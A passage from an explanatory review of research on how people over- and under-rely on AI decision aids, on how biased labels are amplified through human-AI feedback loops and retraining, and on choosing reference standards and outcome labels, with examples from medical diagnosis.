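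Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, accepting it cannot have been sensible delegation. This is true if reliance is judged by outcome, but the participants did not know that the AI was bad at these questions and were not told whether their answers were right. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. People used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice, so some of what looks like over-reliance when judged by outcome may have been a sensible strategy. The experiments also do not show whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

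### Biased diagnoses and missing alerts

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how clinicians respond to an aid that is wrong about particular kinds of patient. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes the experiment, published in JAMA. In it, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than one of these or none.

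Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone and six with an AI that scored each condition from 0 to 100. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the AI. One version gave patients over 80 falsely high scores for pneumonia, and another did the same for heart failure in patients with obesity.

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 73.0% |
| With the standard AI | 75.9% |
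| With the standard AI and explanations | 77.5% |
| With a biased AI | 61.7% |

Clinicians also chose the correct treatment less often with the biased AI (55.1%) than on their own (70.3%).

The explanations were maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the AI. The biased AI's maps often highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have been a warning, but they helped very little. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, accuracy was still about nine percentage points lower than without AI. The clinicians were reading descriptions in an online survey rather than treating patients, and they were not radiologists, who might have noticed sooner that a map made no sense.

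The AI produced a map only for conditions it scored at 50 or more. If it missed a condition, the clinician saw a low score and no map. In human-factors research, an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice. An aid trained on reports that overlook small pockets of fluid would mainly cause omission errors. To find the fluid that the aid missed, a radiologist would have to search the X-ray without a prompt.

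Most of the experiments here provide little evidence about omission errors. The 7% in the pathology study consists entirely of commission errors, and in the puzzle and film experiments the AI was there to supply an answer. The experiments may therefore miss the most common way an aid with an inherited blind spot does harm.

Wrong advice can have a much larger effect than it did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions graded how suspicious each image looked. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

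| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, as it did in the pathology study, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. *Black Box Warning* also cites some evidence from medical practice, in a study of computer readings of the heart's electrical activity that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

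Doctors may recognise a language model's poor answer without being able to find a better one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis, saw a language model's response and tried again. After a biased response, they were far more likely to keep their original answer or give a worse one. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. Yet they rated the biased responses lower, so they had probably noticed a problem. The estimates are extremely imprecise, and an unchanged answer may mean only that the advice was no help, so this is weak evidence of over-reliance.

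### What deliberately wrong advice can show

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong.

| Study | How the wrong advice arose | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Questions chosen because the AI fails on them | Almost always |
| Shaw and Nave | Hidden instructions to a chatbot | About half the time |
| von Felten and colleagues | Equal numbers of right and wrong predictions selected | Half the time |
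| Jabbour and colleagues | Bias built into the AI | Biased for 3 of 6 patients |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated suggestions | 12 of 50 mammograms |
| Rosbach and colleagues | A working model's own mistakes | Substantial errors on about half the images |

Experiments in which the aid errs unusually often are a good way to find out what people do when the advice is wrong. With a realistic aid that errs on one case in fifty, an experiment would need a huge number of cases to measure this. But experiments with unusually frequent errors cannot show how much harm an aid does overall, which also depends on how often it is wrong in practice and how much it helps when it is right.

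Suppose right advice raises accuracy by *G* percentage points, wrong advice lowers it by *L*, and a share *w* of the advice is wrong. The average change in accuracy is

(1 − *w*)*G* − *wL*

so the aid helps overall as long as *w* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, *G* was 25.2 and *L* was 14.3, which puts the limit at 64%. By this measure, access to the chatbot would help people on average even if it were wrong more often than right.

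In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the standard AI raised clinicians' accuracy by only 2.9 points, while the biased one lowered it by 11.3. The limit is therefore about 20%, and the AI would do harm overall if it were biased for a larger share of patients. The clinicians were already right 73% of the time, which left them less to gain and more to lose. Both limits assume that people would respond to advice in the same way however often it was wrong, but they would probably grow warier of an aid with obvious faults.

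### Good advice that people reject

Von Felten and colleagues' experiment with colds, influenza and dengue fever shows what can happen when people notice a fault in an aid. Each participant judged 60 cases with an aid trained on balanced data and 60 with one trained on dengue-heavy data. Each aid was right in exactly half of its cases.

When participants were wrong at first and the aid was right, they switched to the correct answer 55% of the time with the balanced aid but only 12% of the time with the dengue-heavy one. They also kept their correct answers more often with the dengue-heavy aid, 75% of the time compared with 58%. They seem to have noticed that it recommended dengue too often and started to discount most of its advice. Although they rejected much of its correct advice, its bias still influenced them, roughly doubling their odds of choosing dengue over a cold compared with the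 balanced aid.

Some of those rejections may have been sensible. Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, yet even the balanced set contained as many dengue cases as colds. Participants who believed the description had good reason to doubt a dengue diagnosis, but rejecting it counted as under-reliance whenever the fictitious patient did have dengue.

Experts also give good advice too little weight. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI did not help the radiologists on average. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, says in an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's predictions, but less than they should have. Moehring calls this AI neglect.

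The radiologists also showed correlation neglect: they treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read. Confident predictions, especially that a condition was absent, made them more accurate than they were without the AI, but uncertain predictions made them less accurate. An uncertain prediction contains little new information, so even a small mistake in using it can outweigh the benefit. On average, the gains and losses cancelled out.

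Fact-checkers relied too little on an AI, much like the workers on ChatBench, but Moehring and his colleagues found a different cause. The AI gave the probability that a statement was true, and the fact-checkers sometimes overrode it even when that probability was 95%. Suppose a fact-checker is 70% sure that such a statement is false. The AI's odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the statement, and the fact-checker's are 7 to 3 against it. If true and false statements are equally common and the two judgements rest on separate evidence, multiplying 19 by 3/7 gives combined odds of about 8 to 1 in favour, or an 89% chance that the statement is true.

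The fact-checker can reach the opposite conclusion only by weighting the two judgements wrongly. In Kong and colleagues' model, both sets of log-odds should have a weight of 1 when the evidence is separate. People who overrate their own evidence give it a weight above 1, and people who neglect the AI give its evidence a weight below 1. The fact-checker in this example will call the statement false if the AI's weight is less than about 0.29 times their own, whichever weight is wrong. A yes-or-no answer therefore can't show which mistake they made, but a stated probability can, because overconfident people give more extreme ones. Moehring reports that overconfidence explained most of the fact-checkers' under-reliance, whereas AI neglect explained almost all of the radiologists'. Showing the radiologists evidence of the AI's good record would be a natural remedy, but the same evidence might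 do little for the fact-checkers.

Physicians have had similar trouble benefiting from language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with others who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

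Distrust may not be the whole explanation, because a physician has to ask a chatbot the right question to get good advice. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later randomised trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and other recent work suggests that physicians benefit more if they are also trained to use AI.

The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues show that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. In the first, the combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when people were more accurate, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This makes sense if people combine their own judgement with the AI's in much the same way whichever is better. People who are more accurate than the AI can still gain from a few of its good suggestions, but those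 who are less accurate lose accuracy by overruling it.

The size of the shortfall also depends on the accuracy of the aid researchers choose to test. Shaw and Nave's participants solved 46% of the puzzles without the chatbot. Their results imply an average of 51% with a chatbot that was right half the time, which would count as complementarity because it is just above the chatbot's own 50%. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and participants responded to its answers in the same way, they would score 67%. That gain would be far larger, but the result would be a failure by the meta-analyses' standard because the chatbot alone would score 90%.

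## How a small human bias grows through training and use

An aid trained on slightly biased labels can become much more biased than the people who supplied the labels, an effect called bias amplification. People who see the aid's answers can then drift towards them, even in judgements they make before seeing its advice on a case. Their decisions enter the records that developers use to train the next version of the aid, so the bias can build up further.

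### A slight tilt becomes a constant answer

Suppose people label photographs of faces as sad or happy, but the photographs are too blurred to tell which, and 53% of the labels are "sad". A model trained on these labels learns a 0.53 probability of "sad" for every photograph. If the aid displayed that probability, it would pass on a bias of only 3 percentage points. But if it has to give a single answer, it will output "sad" every time, because "sad" matches 53% of the labels and "happy" matches only 47%.

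*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. If two thirds of the labels are "nurse" and nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two jobs, a model is most accurate when it always guesses "nurse", which matches the label in 67% of cases. A model that kept the original proportions by guessing "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would match the label in only 56% of cases. A developer who wants the highest accuracy will therefore choose the first model, which amplifies the bias.

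Collecting more labels for each photograph does not reduce the bias if the developer keeps only the majority answer. If 25 labellers each independently answer "sad" for a blurred face 53% of the time, the majority answer is "sad" for about 62% of the blurred faces, so the bias grows before training begins.

Most tasks include both clear and unclear cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, half show sad people. People label the 70 clear photographs correctly, 35 as sad and 35 as happy. The other 30 are unreadable, and people call 18 of them sad, for a total of 53 "sad" labels. A model that learns the clear cases and guesses "sad" for all the unclear ones gives that answer 65 times, so the bias grows from 3 percentage points to 15.

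Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found almost exactly this increase in an experiment. They showed 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending a sad and a happy expression in known proportions, so they knew that the right answer was "sad" for exactly half of the sets. Participants answered "sad" 53.08% of the time. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the task, when they answered "sad" 56.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the rest.

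The researchers then trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, again half of them sad. It classified 65.33% as sad. To find out why, they trained the same network on three other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Correct labels | Labels' tilt towards "sad" | Network's accuracy | Network's tilt towards "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
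| Correct answers, 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

Three of these label sets had the same tilt, yet the network's tilt ranged from 3 points to 50, the largest possible. When the labels were otherwise correct, the network could learn what a sad face looks like and relied little on guessing. When they were random, it classified every set of faces as sad. Random label noise usually does little harm to a model's answers if there are enough examples, but here it let a small bias determine every answer.

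The network trained on people's answers was slightly more accurate than the people (66% compared with 63%), but its bias was about five times as large. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have considered the network an improvement.

### People drift towards the aid

Glickman and Sharot next tested whether the network's bias would spread to people. Another 50 participants judged 150 sets of faces on their own, then 300 more with the network. Each time they used the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. They changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the network's differed, and almost never when it matched.

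The more important measure is the answer participants gave before seeing the network's. When they worked alone, they called 49.9% of the sets sad. When they worked with the network, their first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time, rising from 50.7% in the first 50 sets to 61.4% in the last 50. They could not have copied these answers from the network's answer to the same set, so they must have picked up its general tendency.

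People who learned from other people did not show the same effect. The researchers showed 50 participants the original group's answers to 100 sets, then asked them to judge ten new sets alone. The participants answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the original group's 53%. When another group worked with these participants' answers instead of the network's, its own first answers hardly changed.

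The network might have had more influence because its answers were more biased or because people respect an AI more than a stranger. To separate these explanations, the researchers misled two more groups about where the answers came from.

| Actual source | Source participants believed in | Switched when it disagreed | Rise in "sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
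| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (not reliable) |

Participants' willingness to switch answers depended mostly on where they believed the other answers came from. They switched about a third of the time when they thought the answers came from an AI, even if the answers really came from people. The drift in their own judgement depended on both the source they believed in and the real one. Glickman and Sharot think the network's bias was easier to learn partly because its answers were less noisy than people's. With only 50 people in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

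A second task separated biased advice from advice that was merely inaccurate. 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, with advice from three simple programs. One program was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors as large as the biased program's but in both directions. Participants decided how much weight to give each program before they saw its estimate, so they had to rely on their general impression of the program.

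Participants' own estimates were 0.6 points too high before they used any program and 2.7 points too high while they used the biased one. The program with random errors did not shift their estimates in either direction. The accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The bias and the improvement both grew with practice when new groups of 50 used only the biased or only the accurate program.

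Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one. Relative to where participants started, both programs had changed their judgements by about the same amount, and people who underestimate an aid's influence have little reason to correct for it.

The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that generates images from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all backgrounds hold only about 44% of these jobs. Before and after seeing a series of the images, 100 participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before and 38% after. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead of the images showed no such increase. This experiment is weaker evidence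 of a lasting change in judgement than the other two, because the choices had no correct answer and participants made them immediately after seeing the images.

### Errors that outlast the aid

If the drift disappeared once people stopped using an aid, a hospital could undo it by switching the aid off. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether it does in three experiments. Participants did a task similar to Shirasuna and colleagues', diagnosing a fictitious disease from the balance of dark and light cells in a tissue sample. In the first two experiments, the aid classified 50 of 60 samples correctly and got the other ten wrong, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

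The first experiment, with 169 students, measured only the immediate effect. Students with the aid misdiagnosed an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online went on to judge 25 more samples without the aid. Those who had used the aid earlier still made its characteristic mistake more than three times as often as those who had never used it.

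The third experiment tested whether practice would protect people. Half of the 197 participants first judged 40 samples alone and made mistakes on only 7% of the critical ones. When they received the aid's advice, their error rate rose to 37%, the same as for participants who had started with the aid. Those participants hardly improved after losing it. About 81% of all participants said they had noticed the aid making mistakes, so noticing was not enough to prevent the effect.

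Some doctors doubted that these results applied to medicine. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, praises the design as psychology but points out that it involved neither medical professionals nor approved diagnostic software. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* by repeating the experiment with 86 medical students. The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample the aid got wrong.

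| Experiment | With the aid | After losing the aid | People who had not used the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% to 6% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |

The students' results are at least as worrying as the public's. But the students were in their first or third year, and comparing two colours requires no medical knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence of how experienced doctors would read real scans.

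The bias also spread to cases the aid had never advised on. After the aid was gone, the researchers included samples that were exactly half dark and half light, which had no right answer. Medical students who had used the aid classified 76% of these in line with its mistake, compared with 39% for the other students. Vicente and Matute had found smaller differences of the same kind in both of their later experiments.

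On the samples where the aid had been right, the students who had used it continued to do slightly better than the others. The difference was tiny because nearly everyone got these samples right anyway. It suggests that people learn from an aid's correct answers as well as its mistakes, as they did in the moving-dots task.

The unaided samples came later in the same session, so these experiments show that the bias lasts for minutes, but not whether it lasts for weeks. The medical students also never learned whether their answers were correct, so a student who repeatedly saw the aid label a certain kind of sample positive might reasonably have concluded that they had misunderstood the rule.

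*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that the bias again carried over, but that a short warning reduced it. In one of the new experiments, some people read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. When they later worked without the aid, they got about 14% of the critical samples wrong, compared with about 28% for people who had not read the warning. The warning made no detectable difference to how people classified the ambiguous samples.

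### Influenced decisions become labels

Developers often speed up labelling by having a model suggest a label and asking a person to accept or correct it. The person's decision then goes straight into the training data for another model. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how well people catch the mistakes. They showed each of 2,784 annotators ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and had deliberately included the kinds of errors that language models had made in earlier work.

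Annotators caught some types of mistake far more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. If these decisions became labels, the checked data would have fewer errors overall, but the remaining errors would be concentrated in the cases that people find hard to understand, where an aid trained on human answers is also likely to be wrong.

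The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed mistakes the annotators would have made by themselves.

The researchers also varied how much work it took to disagree with the model. Half of the annotators only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). A developer who measured only accuracy would miss that the extra work left more of the model's mistakes in the data and added fewer of the annotators' own.

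Annotators who viewed AI favourably let more mistakes through than sceptical ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three correct or three incorrect suggestions.

Agreement between annotators is a poor check on labels that began as suggestions. Beck and colleagues point out that annotators who see the same suggestion may agree because of it, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are. They also cite earlier work in which people who started from suggested labels made more systematic errors, while those who labelled from scratch made more random ones, so suggestions can replace random noise with bias.

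### How far the bias can grow

A simple calculation shows what could happen if developers repeatedly retrained an aid on the decisions of people who use it. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data from such a process. Let *h*₀ be the bias of people who have never used the aid, measured in percentage points, and let *h* be the bias in the decisions that developers use as labels for the current version. Suppose that training multiplies the bias by *m*, so the aid has a bias of *mh*. If people give the aid's answers a weight of *w* and their original judgement a weight of 1 − *w*, their next decisions will have a bias of

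(1 − *w*)*h*₀ + *wmh*

The bias stops changing when this is equal to *h*, which happens at

*h* = (1 − *w*)*h*₀ / (1 − *wm*)

as long as *wm* is less than 1. With an original bias of 3 points, a multiplier of 4 and a weight of 0.2, the bias rises from 3 points to 4.8, then 6.2, then 7.4, and eventually settles at 12. By then the aid itself has a bias of 48 points, so it would answer "sad" for 98% of faces when only half are sad.

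The final bias depends heavily on how much people rely on the aid. If the weight is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the bias settles at only 4.5 points. At a weight of 0.25, *wm* is 1 and the bias grows by 2.25 points every round without settling. Reliance makes people more biased only if training enlarges the bias. If training copies it unchanged, so that *m* is 1, the bias stays at 3 points whatever the weight. An unbiased aid, with an *m* of 0, would reduce it to 2.4 points at a weight of 0.2.

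Glickman and Sharot's face task gives a rough idea of realistic values. The network's tilt was about five times that of its labels, and participants' first answers moved about 40% of the way towards it. That makes *wm* about 2, so the formula has no settling point. But the multiplier would have to fall in later rounds, because an aid's tilt can't exceed 50 points when half of the faces are sad. It would also vary with the amount of noise in the labels. These figures suggest that growth is possible but don't show where it would end.

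Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, generalize this idea by replacing the fixed numbers with a curve that relates the quality of an aid to the quality of the decisions people make with it. Each new version of the aid copies those decisions, so it will be better than the last version if people improved on that version's advice, and worse if they made it worse. The process stops when people's decisions are exactly as good as the aid's advice.

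The process may have several such stopping points, some much better than others, and the quality of the first version can determine which one it reaches. A company that judges its aid by how well it matches staff decisions would see close agreement at any of them, so it could not tell whether the aid and the staff had both become accurate or both become wrong.

Sühr and colleagues estimated part of this curve with a puzzle in which people choose from 18 items to get the most value within a weight limit. The study was completed by 1,408 people. Those given the same bonus and instructions but no aid achieved 90.9% of the best possible value. People whose aid achieved 72% by itself reached 89.4%, and people whose aid achieved 92% reached 92.6%. If each new aid copied the decisions people made with the last one, performance would settle at about 92%, even starting with the worst of these aids.

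This result is much more hopeful than the one from the face task. One likely reason is that the screen showed the total value of both the participant's choice and the aid's, so participants could see when the advice was poor. Even so, they sometimes submitted a choice that was visibly worse than the aid's. A radiologist has no such display and may never find out which reading was right.

### Repeated retraining and its limits

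Taori and Hashimoto retrained models over many rounds, but no people took advice from the models. In each round, the researchers added some new labels from people and some from the current model, then trained a new model on everything collected so far.

They proved that a steady supply of human labels keeps the bias within a limit. Suppose each round adds *H* labels from people and *K* from the model, and that a model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most δ. If the bias in the data has settled at *d* above the people's own, the model's is at most *d* + δ. Only a share *K*/(*H* + *K*) of the new labels has this extra bias, so *d* can be no larger than *K*(*d* + δ)/(*H* + *K*), which means no larger than *K*δ/*H*. Adding δ gives the most by which the model's bias can exceed the people's:

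δ(*H* + *K*)/*H*

The limit is 2δ if half of the new labels come from people and 5δ if only a fifth do. Retraining the model more times does not change this limit, provided that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

The limit is useful only if δ is small to begin with. In one experiment, the models labelled photographs of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people labelled were women. The first model gave the label "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when half of the new labels came from people and 97% when a fifth did. For activities with mostly men, the models' answers shifted towards men.

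The bias hardly grew in another experiment, where half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.3 percentage points when people supplied half of the new labels and by 0.8 points when they supplied a fifth. The model also became more accurate because it had more data, so a developer could easily overlook a slowly growing bias.

How a model chooses its answer also affects how much a bias grows. Taori and Hashimoto retrained a small language model, GPT-2, over 13 rounds and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average count rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the model searched for the most likely continuation, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it picked words at random according to their probabilities. This fits the example of the doctors and nurses, where always giving the most likely answer amplified the bias and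 random choice did not.

None of these studies tested the whole loop over several rounds. Glickman and Sharot ran it once and did not train a new network on the answers their network had influenced. Sühr and colleagues state that they did not run successive rounds, and they trained their aids on optimal solutions instead of people's answers. The people who provided labels for Taori and Hashimoto had not been influenced by the models. There is good evidence for the separate steps, but it is still a prediction that a bias will keep growing as it passes between people and models.

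Fresh labels should also limit that growth if they come from people independent of the aid. In the illustration that settled at 12 points, taking half of the labels in each round from people who had never used the aid would hold the bias in the labels to 4.5 points. Asking regular users to switch the aid off for a day might not work as well, since Vicente and Matute's participants kept making their aid's mistakes after it was gone. Completely independent labels would still contain the original 3 points of bias.

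Feedback on outcomes could reduce the bias below that level, because it can correct both the people and the labels. A radiologist who learns that a patient did have fluid around the lung can revise their judgement, and the developer can correct the label. But untested patients often have no recorded outcome, so an illness that both the aid and the doctor miss may never be discovered.

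## Finding and correcting an aid's inherited errors

To find an inherited error, a hospital has to compare the aid's advice with answers that do not contain the same error. An evaluation fails to do this if its reference standard comes from the same source as the training labels. It then scores users as correct when they accept the aid's wrong advice and as mistaken when they rightly override it.

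Suppose 10 of 100 X-rays show small pockets of fluid, and the labels wrongly read "absent" for all 10. The other 90 labels are right, and the aid has learned to reproduce all 100. Working alone, a radiologist is right on 84 of the 90 and spots the fluid in 7 of the 10. With the aid, the radiologist is right on 87 of the 90 but spots the fluid in only 2 of the 10.

| | Correct by the patients' true condition | Correct by the labels |
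|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 90 | 100 |
| Radiologist alone | 91 | 87 |
| Radiologist with aid | 89 | 95 |

The aid makes the radiologist slightly worse, but a hospital that trusted the labels would conclude that the aid was perfect and had produced a gain of 8 points. It would count the 8 small pockets the radiologist now misses as correct acceptances, and the 2 they still report as under-reliance. If it then trained its radiologists to score better on this test, they would learn to stop reporting small pockets.

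### One experiment scored twice

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same decisions against two reference standards. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI, 28 days apart. In the AI session, the students gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and could then change their own. The AI had been trained on the grades in a public collection of knee X-rays. The researchers chose the images so that the AI agreed with the collection's label on 35 of the 50, which meant the students would see both good and bad advice.

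Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). According to the public labels, 25 of the 50 knees were healthy (grade 0) and 25 had the disease (grade 2 or above). A radiologist and two trainee radiologists regraded all 50 without seeing the public labels or the AI's answers. They gave 23 of them grade 1, which is too uncertain to count as either healthy or diseased.

| Reference standard | Images scored | Students alone | Students with AI | Gain |
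|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 4.9 points (*p* = 0.002) |
| New panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 2.4 points (*p* = 0.178) |

The AI clearly helped when judged by the public labels. Using the panel's grades instead halved the gain, which was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis, although two secondary tests still found a small effect (*p* = 0.037 and 0.046).

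Most of the difference came from leaving out the 23 uncertain images. On the other 27, the public labels also gave a small gain that was not significant. The AI had mainly helped with knees the experts could not classify, where it moved students towards the public label. When the researchers scored all 50 images, the gain disappeared if they counted the uncertain ones as healthy, and was small and not significant if they counted them as diseased.

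The problem in the 100-case example affected only two images. The panel found osteoarthritis in five knees with the public label "healthy". The AI had also missed it in two of them, so 51 decisions to agree with the AI changed from correct acceptance to over-reliance. The AI had detected it in the other three, so 101 decisions changed from over-reliance to correct acceptance. Baltay and colleagues conclude that their data do not show the AI sharing the labels' errors.

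The panel's grades are not clearly better than the public ones. Its three members agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their grades were higher on average than those in the public collection. They judged that 21 of the 27 images they could classify showed the disease, so a student who diagnosed it every time would have scored 77.8%, almost as much as the students scored alone. The study is therefore good evidence that a conclusion about an aid can depend on the reference standard, but it does not show which standard is right. The choice of standard also affected a finding about personality. Extraverted students seemed less accurate by the public labels, but the association reversed and was no longer significant by the panel's grades.

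### Training on outcomes instead of judgements

A developer can avoid copying radiologists' misjudgements by using labels that do not come from radiologists. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes an example that used the same public knee collection. Black and low-income patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade, which led some researchers to suspect a cause outside the knee, such as stress. To test this idea, the computer scientist Jure Leskovec and his colleagues trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee.

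According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the team trained the network on data from 2,877 patients and tested it on another 1,295. The team kept some expert judgement by also training the network to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

The team then measured how much of the racial difference in pain each measure of severity could explain. Comparing patients with the same radiologist's grade reduced the difference by 9%, while comparing patients with the same score from the network reduced it by 43%. Leskovec concludes that much of the unexplained pain comes from the knee, and that the standard grading scale, which dates from the 1950s, leaves out some of the signs. An aid trained to reproduce the grades would have missed those signs too.

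This conclusion would be weaker if the network could recognise a patient's race from the X-ray, as other models can from chest X-rays, because it could then predict more pain for Black patients without finding the cause. Networks trained without Black patients predicted pain less well than networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups.

### When the outcome is biased too

One objection to this remedy is that outcomes also depend on human decisions. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm that Guerdan and colleagues later reanalysed. US health systems use it to choose patients for extra-care programmes. Its label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year, which can be measured without anyone judging how ill the patient is.

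The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. If Black and White patients with the same score had been equally ill, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7%.

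Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same kind of information but with different labels. They looked at the 3% of patients each model rated as highest risk.

| Label | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs from that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

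Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The model trained on illness was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, so a developer who judged the models only by how well they predicted costs would have chosen the most biased one.

Doctors did little to correct the bias. The algorithm referred patients with moderately high scores to their own doctors, who saw information from their records and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have made it 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole shortfall.

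The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with illness. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the new label reduced one measure of the bias by 86%, while the trade publication HealthExec gives 84%.

The new label still depends on human decisions, since a chronic condition enters the record only if someone diagnoses it. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, and again found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. But these measurements exist only for patients who had the tests, which is another case of selective labels. The programme could also distort the outcome being predicted. If extra care prevents a patient's illness, the record will look as though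 the patient never needed the care. The researchers checked for this and ruled out a large effect.

An outcome can be as biased as a judgement, but it does not have to be free of error to improve an aid. Its errors mainly need to fall in different cases from those of the person who will use the aid. Patients' pain reports are imprecise, but there is no particular reason for patients to overstate their pain in the same cases where a radiologist misreads their X-rays. Costs are a worse choice because the unequal care that lowers some patients' costs can also leave their illnesses undiagnosed, so the doctor and the aid may both underestimate how ill the same patient is.

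### Leaving out information that carries the bias

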